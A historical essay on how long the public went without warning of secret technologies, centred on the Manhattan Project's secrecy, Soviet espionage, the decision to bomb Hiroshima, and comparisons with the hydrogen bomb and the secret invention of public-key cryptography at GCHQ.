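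Flerov joined the armed forces after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, but kept up with uranium research whenever he could. Foreign journals had regularly published articles on the subject before the war. According to the biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that these articles had stopped appearing and inferred that governments had classified the work because they were trying to build an atomic bomb.

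In 1942 Georgy Flerov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, arguing that fast neutrons could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He enclosed pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not answer, Flerov wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the Soviet work. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* profile says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

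Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, which looks too early. American editors began withholding fission papers only in mid-1940, and a gap in a journal takes time to notice. In February 1941, the Soviet physicist Maslov still supported his case for atomic weapons with "numerous recent research papers", most of them from abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) dates Flerov's letter to Stalin to April 1942.

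The earlier date may come from a different silence. Flerov and Petrzhak published their important discovery in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and American physicists did not respond. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books attributes this to caution and repeats a story, drawn from the book *The Advisors*, that the silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans had something to hide. If so, the Americans fell silent in 1940 and the Soviets worked out why some time later. The firmest evidence that the Soviets made this inference is from 1942.

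Wellerstein mentions that a few others besides the Soviets worked out the secret of the project, including a group of physicists in India.

Such an inference requires expert knowledge. Flerov had to know which papers should have existed, and that physicists were unlikely to have lost interest in the most exciting topic in their field. An ordinary newspaper reader would not have noticed that the *Physical Review* had stopped publishing on fission. Even an expert could infer from the missing papers only that a programme probably existed, not how far it had got or whether it would succeed.

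### What Soviet spies obtained

By the time Flerov wrote to Stalin, Soviet intelligence had known about British atomic research for about seven months. In September 1941 it received a summary of Britain's MAUD report. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, though he denied it in 1993. Because Briggs had not shown the report to the American scientists, Soviet intelligence may have read a summary slightly before they did.

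The spies' main discoveries are set out below, with dates from Ord and the Department of Energy. Question marks indicate uncertain sources.

| Date | Source | What the Soviets learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross (?) | The conclusions of the MAUD report |
| Early 1942 | Several spies | Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb |
| March 1943 | Klaus Fuchs (?) | A reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb |
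| Spring 1943 | "Perseus", never identified | Summaries of 237 secret research papers |
| Summer 1943 | "Quantum", never identified | Details of gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235 |
| October or November 1944 | Theodore Hall | How the implosion bomb worked |
| February 1945 | Donald Maclean (?) | The United States and Britain were cornering the world's uranium supply |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass | Details of the explosive charges and the device that started the chain reaction |
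| October 1945 | Klaus Fuchs | A very detailed account of the implosion bomb |

Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British, was among the most valuable spies. Hall was a young American physicist there, and Greenglass was an Army machinist. None of the three knew that the others were spying. Like most of the atomic spies, they acted out of political conviction, and the Soviet Union was an American ally at the time. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who he was.

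American counterintelligence did catch some people. In February 1943 it learned that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at Berkeley. It put the physicists under surveillance and, where possible, had them drafted and posted away from sensitive work. In early 1944 the project dismissed several employees of its Chicago laboratory whom the FBI suspected of passing on secrets. But counterintelligence did not catch Fuchs, Hall or Greenglass during the war.

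In 1944 Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, noted that his latest batch of intelligence documents came to about 3,000 pages. The device that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was virtually identical in design to the one the Americans had tested in July 1945. The Department of Energy estimates that espionage saved the Soviets at least 12 to 18 months, and Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. These figures are guesses, because shortages, including of uranium, also held the programme back. According to Kurchatov, uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

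Even with so much information, the Soviet leaders hesitated. When Maslov and his colleagues in Kharkov proposed a uranium weapon, senior scientists advised against it. In an expert finding, *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel*, Shukhovitsky (1941) set out their doubts that anyone could build one under existing conditions, and the government did not start a military programme. Stalin approved a small programme around the end of 1942. On 29 September 1944 Kurchatov was still pleading for more support. He wrote to Lavrenty Beria, the commissar for internal affairs, about the "colossal development" of the work abroad. Three days later, in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, Merkulov (1944) reported that, on Beria's instructions, his intelligence service was seeking more details. The large expansion Kurchatov wanted came only after Hiroshima.

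### The German physicists at Farm Hall

Germany had its own uranium project and tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but most of its agents were soon caught and none got inside the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy says that German physicists heard rumours and suspected that Britain or the United States was working on a bomb, but learned nothing more. Their conversations after Hiroshima show that they were largely unprepared for the news despite their suspicions.

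In the summer of 1945 the British were holding ten leading German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, where hidden microphones recorded their conversations. On the evening of 6 August a British officer told Otto Hahn, the chemist who had discovered fission, about the bomb, and Hahn told the others at dinner.

According to the transcripts, Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium". When the others said no, he replied that it had nothing to do with atoms. He suggested that some amateur in America had bluffed the authorities. He could believe that the Allies had about ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. Later that evening, a fuller BBC report persuaded the group that the bomb was real.

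Heisenberg's doubts made sense if a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, because separating that much would have been hopeless. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, most of it uranium-235. Within about a week, Heisenberg had reconsidered the problem and given his colleagues a lecture that explained much better how the bomb worked.

Pride may have contributed to the disbelief, since the Germans had thought they were ahead. They already suspected that the Allies were working on a bomb, but their conversations suggest that the most important thing the Allies had hidden from them was that one was practical. Once they accepted that it had worked, a good physicist could work out much of the reasoning in days, though building a bomb would still have taken years and enormous factories.

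### Why the leaks did not warn the public

If Raper had guessed correctly and people had believed him, the American public would have had almost 17 months of warning before Hiroshima. His readers had little chance of guessing correctly themselves, because every fact he reported about Los Alamos also fitted a more ordinary weapon. The United States was running dozens of secret military projects, and a fenced laboratory with explosions nearby was what one would expect of a programme to develop better shells. A sceptical reader who laughed at the engine-stopping beam might well have dismissed the accurate details too.

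Anyone who guessed that the laboratory was building an atomic bomb would still have had to believe that the project could succeed. Experts such as Heisenberg and the Soviet reviewers of 1941 doubted that a practical bomb was possible, and a newspaper reader in Cleveland could hardly have been more confident. Only official confirmation could have settled the question, and without it even a correct article would have been one more rumour about a wonder weapon. The government had strong reasons to refuse that confirmation.

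Censorship kept related facts from being published together. In 1943 the government asked editors not to mention atomic energy, and when one newspaper slipped, officials could stop others from repeating the story. They could protect the secret without suppressing every fact, as long as they kept a national magazine from mentioning both atom smashing and a physicist at a secret laboratory in the same article.

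The people who worked out the secret, or stole it, did not intend to tell the American public. Flerov wrote to the Soviet government, which did not want to reveal what it knew, and the spies reported to the same government. Anyone in Washington who heard the rumours could tell a colleague but would have struggled to get them into print. Any of these people might have helped to shorten the disclosure delay, but none had both the evidence and a reason to publish it.

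Local people had the most clues about the project, but they eventually stopped asking about it. A. J. Connell, the director of the boys' school that the laboratory had replaced, told Colonel Ashbridge that everyone in Santa Fe knew there was some sort of scientific project at Los Alamos, but that their curiosity had died down after several months in which nobody found out anything more.

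## From the first reactor to Hiroshima, and what was decided before the public knew

Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The Army exploded a test bomb in New Mexico, in an operation called Trinity, on 16 July 1945, and bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Hiroshima came 978 days after the reactor and 21 days after the test. Truman announced the bomb only after its use, so the disclosure delay took up the whole interval on either count:

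- from the reactor: 978 − 978 = 0 days of warning
- from the test: 21 − 21 = 0 days of warning

The reactor proved much less than the test did. It showed that a chain reaction could sustain itself slowly in natural uranium, but not that one could produce an explosion. As late as 23 April 1945, Groves reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that unsolved scientific difficulties had ended his hopes of having an implosion bomb by late spring. In December 1942, the government could have announced that a bomb had become more likely, but not that one would work.

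Trinity is an imperfect marker too, because it tested only the implosion bomb, the plutonium design that the Army dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August. The Hiroshima bomb had a simpler design, in which an explosive charge shot one piece of uranium-235 down a gun barrel into another. Groves expected it to be ready around 1 August and did not plan a full test, so its first full-scale trial was the attack on Hiroshima. That design's first success was also the event that caused its large effects, so no disclosure policy could have warned the public between the two.

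| Date | Event | Days from Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 1942 | First self-sustaining chain reaction | 978 before |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany's surrender takes effect | 90 before |
| 31 May 1945 | Officials reject a demonstration of the bomb | 67 before |
| 11 June 1945 | Chicago scientists finish the Franck Report | 56 before |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test | 21 before |
| 17 July 1945 | Szilard's petition | 20 before |
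| 26 July 1945 | Potsdam Declaration | 11 before |
| 6 August 1945 | Bombing of Hiroshima and Truman's announcement | 0 |
| 12 August 1945 | Release of the Smyth Report | 6 after |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act | 360 after |

### Why three weeks were enough

The United States built the factories before it knew whether the bomb would work. The programme's leaders agreed on an all-out effort in December 1941. They met again in January 1942 to estimate how soon each method of making bomb material would produce results, but their forecasts were, according to Smyth, "no more than guesses". They then pursued several methods at once. Ord reports that 89% of the cost of the main uranium plant, which used gaseous diffusion, went on construction and 11% on operation. By July 1945 the programme had spent most of the money and the plants were producing material.

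Some of this was unavoidable, since nobody could test a plutonium bomb without first making plutonium. But the Army had also built plants to supply many bombs, modified the aircraft, and trained the crews. Two weeks after Trinity, Groves (1945), in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, told the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that the last parts of the gun-type bomb had reached Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers would fly. If the government had waited for a successful test before ordering the factories, years would have passed between that test and the bomb's use.

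In the same memorandum, Groves expected three or four more bombs in September, three or four in October, at least five in November and seven in December. That makes at least 18 in four months, on top of the first three. According to another July memorandum, held by the National Security Archive, the December figure depended on redesigning the implosion bomb to use both plutonium and uranium-235.

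On 10 August Groves (1945) wrote that his staff had gained four days in manufacture and that the next bomb should be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. The original order to the bomber force allowed it to drop further bombs as they arrived, so until that day a third city could be attacked without a new decision. Marshall's handwritten reply, in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (1945), forbade using the third bomb without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet the same day that the atomic bombing would stop.

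Groves's schedule may have been optimistic. Estimates made shortly after the war put annual production at six gun-type bombs and ten to twelve implosion bombs. According to figures in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the United States had built only nine bombs by the end of its 1946 tests, though by then production was no longer urgent.

### A jump in energy but not in cost

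Grace (2015) writes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight, and that by 1945 the best, the atomic bomb, was 4,500 times as powerful. That figure counts the weight of the whole bomb. Plutonium alone releases about three million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts, a research group that studies sudden technological progress, calculates that explosives would have needed about 7,000 years to improve this much at their earlier rate.

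Measured by cost, Ord finds no jump. He sets aside the expense of developing the bomb and asks what one more implosion bomb would have cost, and concludes that it was probably still dearer than an equivalent amount of TNT. The figures from AI Impacts, in 2014 dollars, point the same way:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
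| One more implosion bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine bombs, development included | $111,000 |

This evidence is weak, as AI Impacts says. The price of an extra bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The conventional figures leave out casings and fuses, and none of the figures include delivery, which favoured the atomic bomb because a single aircraft could carry it. But the gun-type bomb looks even less cost-effective. On Ord's estimates, it cost about $97 million to produce and released the energy of 13,000 tons of TNT, or roughly $7,500 a ton in wartime dollars. TNT had cost about $880 a ton around 1920, when prices in general were similar.

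One can object that cost per ton is the wrong measure. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, includes the argument that there are only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear, and that a weapon's energy for its weight matters greatly in war. This seems right about the bomb's military importance, but Ord's point is no less useful to someone looking for signs of a breakthrough. The American air force could already destroy cities. Its raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people in a day, compared with about 70,000 who died immediately at Hiroshima. An observer who tracked only the cost or scale of bombing might have seen nothing unusual coming. Ord thinks the bomb's most remarkable military effect was on morale.

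Grace adds that people who cite the bomb as a precedent for sudden progress in AI usually mean how abruptly a pile of uranium goes from inert to highly reactive as more is added, rather than the jump in explosive power. That jump came from the difference in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions.

### Whether a test could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group under Oppenheimer was studying whether an atomic explosion could set off a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller noticed that such an explosion would create more intense heat than had ever existed on earth. Great heat makes light nuclei fuse, which releases more heat, so in theory the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea might start a fusion reaction that spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to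 accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

The physicists did the calculations at once and concluded that the bomb could not set the air on fire. Such a fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. Project scientists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They found that radiation losses always exceeded the gains, even when they assumed nitrogen was far more reactive than they believed it was.

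The report was less certain by its end. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, it allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and called further work highly desirable. By then five atomic bombs had exploded. At Trinity, the flash lasted so much longer than James Conant expected that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing that the hydrogen bomb was safe, so he may have exaggerated.

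The scientists got the answer right, but they may not have checked it carefully enough. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite even an ocean with twenty times the actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Ord argues that when everyone's life is at stake, the chance of a serious mistake in the calculation should be below 1%, and he doubts that it was. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 5 megatons for a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo and got three times that, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. They had overlooked a reaction, and the 1946 report could not rule out the same kind of mistake for the atmosphere.

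Wartime secrecy kept the calculation from outside reviewers, and the people checking it wanted the bomb to succeed. Ord suggests the project could have set up one team to argue against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. Both teams could have worked in secret, so secrecy only partly excuses the lack of independent scrutiny.

Outsiders objected once they had the chance. Early in 1946, before the first underwater test, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Hans Bethe that the case for running even a slight risk of igniting the sea looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He worried less about ignition than about the public turning against science if it learned how flimsy the argument for safety had been. His letter reached Groves, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

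### Deciding how to use the bomb

In 1941 Roosevelt confined atomic policy to a small group of senior officials, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, since the scientists were thinking harder about the consequences than the politicians were. Bohr still proposed to Roosevelt in 1944 that they tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, which might prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was receptive, but Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, rejected the idea without considering it.

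In May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. The Nuclear Museum lists wartime controls, post-war legislation and "later publicity" among the committee's official tasks. When it met on 31 May, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The members discussed and rejected this over lunch. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought that the bomb might fail, that Japan might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of a new weapon. They favoured dropping the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

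A committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed. The physicist James Franck chaired it, and Szilard and Seaborg were members. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) focused on the arms race they expected after the war with Japan. They argued that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the basic facts. After that, the country's safety would depend on an international agreement, which a surprise attack would make harder to get. In a passage reprinted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), they asked who would trust a proposal to abolish such weapons from a country capable of "secretly preparing and suddenly releasing" one. They wanted to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations.

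Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but one of Stimson's aides put him off with a false excuse. The Interim Committee had meanwhile asked its scientific panel (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton) to look for a demonstration that might end the war, but the panel could not think of one. On 16 June the panel recommended that, before using the bomb, the government tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that it might soon be ready, and invite their suggestions for cooperation (Science Panel, 1945). On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its advice to bomb without warning. It thought Truman need only mention a new kind of weapon to the allies when he went to Germany in July.

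The two groups of scientists differed mainly over which danger mattered more. The panel gave great weight to saving American lives in the war with Japan, and many estimates of the deaths in an invasion far exceeded the number the bombs would kill. Franck's committee gave more weight to the danger of a future nuclear war. Physicists had no special authority on this question of values and political judgement, and few people outside the project knew that anyone was considering it.

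On 17 July, the day after Trinity, Szilard and 69 other project scientists signed a petition to Truman. They asked him to consider the danger of starting an arms race, and not to use the bomb unless Japan had first had a chance to surrender, knowing the full terms. The petition never reached him. Groves took action against Szilard and, according to Ord, dismissed many of the signatories.

Secrecy may also have encouraged the use of the bomb. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, had told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. If Congress had debated the spending earlier, officials would have had less reason to fear having to justify it later. Nobody knows how much this concern influenced Truman, and the only source for Byrnes's remark is Szilard, who opposed the bombing.

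The last opportunity to warn Japan was the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, in which the Allies demanded unconditional surrender. A cover note to an early draft, apparently from Stimson to Truman and published by the State Department, explained that the draft did not mention any new weapon. The writer thought the government would almost certainly issue the warning together with the bomb, and assumed that someone would then revise the text. The final declaration still did not mention the weapon. Truman later wrote in a note, held by the Truman Library, that Japan had been given its chance to surrender and had refused. Ord answers that Japan could not make an informed decision about a weapon it had not heard of.

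An informed American public might well have made the same choice as Truman. After more than three years of war with Japan, many voters would have wanted the quickest end to it. But Truman would have had to defend the decision before the attack, against arguments such as Franck's.

### The cover story and the planned announcement

The Army could not hide an explosion as large as Trinity. Two days later, Groves (1945) told Stimson in *The Test* that people had seen the light up to about 180 miles away and that the blast had broken a window 125 miles away. By eleven o'clock on the morning of the test, the Associated Press in Albuquerque was receiving reports from all over New Mexico. Groves then had the commander of the nearby air base announce that a remote ammunition magazine had blown up without hurting anyone. With the help of the Office of Censorship, he limited the news to this statement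 and brief eyewitness accounts in local papers.

The statement added that the weather's effect on exploded gas shells might require the Army to move a few civilians out of their homes temporarily. No gas shells had exploded, but the Army feared radioactive dust, which it detected up to 120 miles away. The story would have given it a harmless-sounding reason to evacuate people. Groves reported that no evacuation had been necessary, and that his staff were still measuring the radioactivity to protect the government's interests against future claims.

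At Albuquerque airport, General Thomas Farrell overheard employees talking about the flash from the Trinity test. One said that if a few exploding bombs could do that, it must be terrible to have them fall on a city. The employee had seen the test from 120 miles away and thought about its consequences, but had no reason to suspect a new weapon because of the false explanation given for the flash.

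Officials had planned the real disclosure in advance and had a draft of Truman's announcement more than a week before the test. Groves wanted the Smyth Report partly because the project's scientists would soon return to their universities and start talking. By publishing a good deal, he could make clear what they were free to discuss and what they had to keep secret.

The report gave the Soviet Union little that its spies had not already supplied, though it did confirm their sometimes unreliable information. The most useful clue was the Army's removal of a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which substances produced by fission absorb neutrons and slow or stop the chain reaction. The sentence appeared in the first edition but not the next. Soviet readers compared the two line by line, noticed that it was missing and realised that the problem was important.

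### What public debate changed

The government began planning the post-war control of atomic energy before the public knew about the atomic project. On 19 July, two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, were among the guests at a meeting of the Interim Committee (1945). They had drafted a bill, and on 3 October Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a version of it in Congress. The May-Johnson bill proposed a part-time commission with sweeping powers over atomic research, allowed serving military officers to run it, and set heavy penalties for security breaches.

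May planned to finish with the bill after one day of hearings. But scientists who had spent years under Groves's rules could by then speak in public, and many went to Washington to oppose it. They objected to the Army's influence and to the penalties, which they feared would stifle research. May had to reopen the hearings, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill. A Senate committee under Brien McMahon then held long public hearings and produced a different bill. Truman signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners instead of the Army.

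Public debate therefore changed who controlled the bomb within a year, but it did much less to reduce secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill. The final act made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it and allowed the death penalty in the worst cases. The debate over sharing the bomb with other countries also had little effect. Stimson told the cabinet in September 1945 that "the secret will give itself away", according to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), but Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson disagreed. Talks on international control began at the United Nations in 1946 and failed.

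The Atomic Energy Act became law 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. A debate of that length would have fit into the 978 days between the first reactor and the bombing, but not into the three weeks that followed the Trinity test.

### Would earlier publicity have helped Germany?

The Americans had a very good reason for secrecy in December 1942. Ord believes that good information about their effort that year would very likely have led Germany to expand its own. In April, German physicists had shown that their experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, about three months before the Americans did. Werner Heisenberg later realised that this had been the moment to ask for a much larger programme, but he and his colleagues did not, and the work lost priority. Germany could have afforded a larger programme, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent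 on the Manhattan Project.

One reply is that ignorance also drove the race. In 1943 American scientists, who had no idea how far the Germans had got, feared an attack with radioactive poisons and began theoretical work on such poisons themselves. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known Germany would fail. These examples support better spying on Germany, which the Allies did surprisingly little of until late in the war. They give no reason to think that telling Germany about the American programme would have been safe.

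Keeping the bomb programme secret from Germany did not require keeping so much from Congress. Officials could have briefed more than a handful of members in confidence, at some risk of leaks, and let them question the programme's purpose as well as its budget.

The German danger also ended before the most important decisions. Germany's surrender took effect on 8 May 1945, so fear of a German bomb can justify silence for only the first 888 of the 978 days between the first reactor and Hiroshima. The Interim Committee's advice, the Franck Report, Trinity and Szilard's petition all came in the remaining 90. Japan was still fighting, but its atomic programme, which had grown to about 100 researchers, had no prospect of producing a bomb in time. The remaining reasons for silence were to surprise Japan and to keep American methods from the Soviet Union. Soviet spies had already obtained many of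 those methods, so by the summer of 1945 secrecy about the bomb's existence mainly affected the Japanese and the American public.

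## Other secret programmes and when the public learned of them

The American public had no warning of the atomic bomb, but other secret technologies became public at very different stages. Of the six below, the public learned of one nearly three years before it worked and of another about thirty years after it had affected the course of a war.

Colossus was a computer that British codebreakers used against German teleprinter ciphers. GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency. The F-117 was an American attack aircraft shaped to evade radar. Biopreparat was a network of nominally civilian Soviet institutes that developed biological weapons. The dates for Colossus, the F-117 and Biopreparat are the ones usually given and are approximate. The other dates, except the one for the 1954 fallout, come from documents discussed below.

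| Programme | First success | Public disclosure | Large effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Winter of 1943–44 | Mid-1970s | 1944 |
| US hydrogen bomb | 1 November 1952 | Programme in January 1950, success in November 1952 | Fallout from a test in March 1954 |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | November 1973 | By other researchers in 1976–77, by GCHQ in December 1997 | Arms-control monitoring by 1986, internet security later |
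| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM | By 1974 | By other researchers in 1990, by IBM's team soon afterwards | No clear date |
| F-117 | First flight in 1981 | 1988 | Gulf War, 1991 |
| Biopreparat | No single date (founded in the early 1970s) | 1992 | No confirmed use of its weapons |

Warning times therefore ranged from none for Colossus to about nine years for public-key cryptography, if its use in arms-control monitoring counts as a large effect. Biopreparat's warning time can't be measured, because nobody is known to have used its weapons. The hydrogen bomb and public-key cryptography are the best documented of the six, and they differ most from the atomic bomb.

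### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 the United States detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how Truman at first wanted to keep the discovery secret to avoid a panic. David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, helped persuade him that the Soviets would probably announce the test anyway, and Truman released a short statement.

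Officials and scientists then began arguing in secret about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which would use fusion and might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Physicists had worked on the theory for seven years without practical results. Some advisers wanted to build the bomb as fast as possible, but Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi thought it was evil from any point of view.

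Senator Johnson made the subject public when he let slip the figure of a thousand on television, but Time magazine reported it as exciting Washington gossip. Johnson sat on the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy, so he was about as well placed as any leaker could be, yet the news still needed official confirmation.

In a 1949 memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commissioners told Truman that public discussion was inescapable, necessary and desirable. They wanted him to state the essential facts, warning that people would otherwise argue from leaks and irresponsible guesses. They thought the public's reception of his statement on the Soviet test was a good precedent.

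According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, the *New York Times* carried a long article about the weapon on 18 January 1950. Its readers had less than two weeks to influence Truman's decision. On 31 January he announced that he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb" (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950) set out the range of opinion on the policy in mid-February, after Truman had already chosen it.

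When Truman announced the programme, nobody yet knew whether it would succeed. The first full test took place on 1 November 1952 (Hirsch and Mathews, *1990*, 2025), 1,005 days after his announcement. The public had much more anticipatory warning than in 1939, because the president had confirmed that his government was trying to build the weapon.

Officials were less open about the success. The Commission announced only that it had completed experiments "contributing to the development of thermonuclear weapons". In CBS's *1952. Bill Downs and Edward R. Murrow on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1952), Murrow told viewers that this probably meant the hydrogen bomb. The disclosure delay was at most a few weeks, if we count an announcement that journalists had to interpret. In March 1954, about sixteen months after the first success, the Castle Bravo test spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese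 fishing boat.

The public learned of the hydrogen bomb early partly by luck, since Johnson might have kept quiet. But circumstances had also changed since 1942. Everyone knew that atomic weapons worked and that a rival had them. Members of a civilian commission were willing to argue for disclosure, and members of a congressional committee knew enough to leak information.

### Public-key cryptography

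Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key beforehand, and delivering keys safely was a large burden on armed forces. James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, thought sharing a key was unavoidable, because the recipient would need to know something that an eavesdropper did not.

In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis credits a 1944 Bell Telephone report with changing his mind. In the scheme it proposed, the person receiving a call would add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear the noise mixed with the speech, but the recipient could subtract it because he had made it. The callers needed no shared secret as long as the recipient took part in the scrambling. In bed one night, Ellis asked himself whether ordinary encrypted messages could work the same way, and within minutes he proved that they could in principle. He wrote up the proof in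 January 1970.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found the first workable method in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them private and sends out only their product, N. Anyone can then encrypt a message, written as a number M, by calculating

C = M^N (mod N)

which means the remainder when M^N is divided by N. If P is 5 and Q is 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. To decrypt it, the recipient first finds a number P′ for which P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1. Here P′ is 5, and 18^5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The same procedure with P and Q exchanged gives a remainder of 2 on division by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both results is 2, the original message. An eavesdropper who knows only N would have to find its prime factors, which is easy for 35 but extremely hard when N has hundreds of digits.

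GCHQ kept all this secret, and academics in the United States reached the same ideas independently.

| Idea | GCHQ report | Open publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | About 6 years 5 months |
| A method based on prime factors | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | About 3 years 4 months |
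| Two people can agree on a key in public | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 3 months |

The last gap is misleadingly short, because Malcolm Williamson wrote up the idea long after he had it. RSA, the method of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is a slightly more general version of Cocks's method.

GCHQ did not reveal its part until 16 December 1997, according to the journalist Duncan Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers*. Ellis had written his history ten years earlier, but the agency explained that it had decided on balance to keep the record internal, as quoted in Gutmann's *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997). The public waited 24 years to learn what Cocks had done, but only a little over three to learn of a similar method. The shorter delay is the relevant measure of warning, since people can prepare for a capability without knowing who had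 it first.

The historian Judith Field complained that outsiders could not check the dates of GCHQ's papers because it had released web versions that looked edited instead of the originals. Whitfield Diffie, who had the most to lose from GCHQ's claim, still accepted that it was probably right in substance.

Campbell argues that the secrecy did harm. By 1986 American engineers were using RSA in sealed monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site, and one of the leading designers had first read about the idea in *Scientific American*. Earlier publication might have brought such monitoring forward, though the Soviet Union would also have had to agree to it. Campbell's argument is stronger when applied to GCHQ's own work. In one of his reports Williamson admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. An academic could have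 asked specialists anywhere in the world. GCHQ seems to have made no use of its discovery before others published it.

A secret from the same field lasted much longer. Around 1974 a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the US government adopted in 1977. The team already knew about *differential cryptanalysis*, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a known difference and follows that difference through the cipher. The technique relies on a cancellation. If a cipher combines messages a and b with a key k by the operation ⊕, which compares them bit by bit, then

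(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

and the unknown key drops out. With enough pairs, the attacker can work back to the key.

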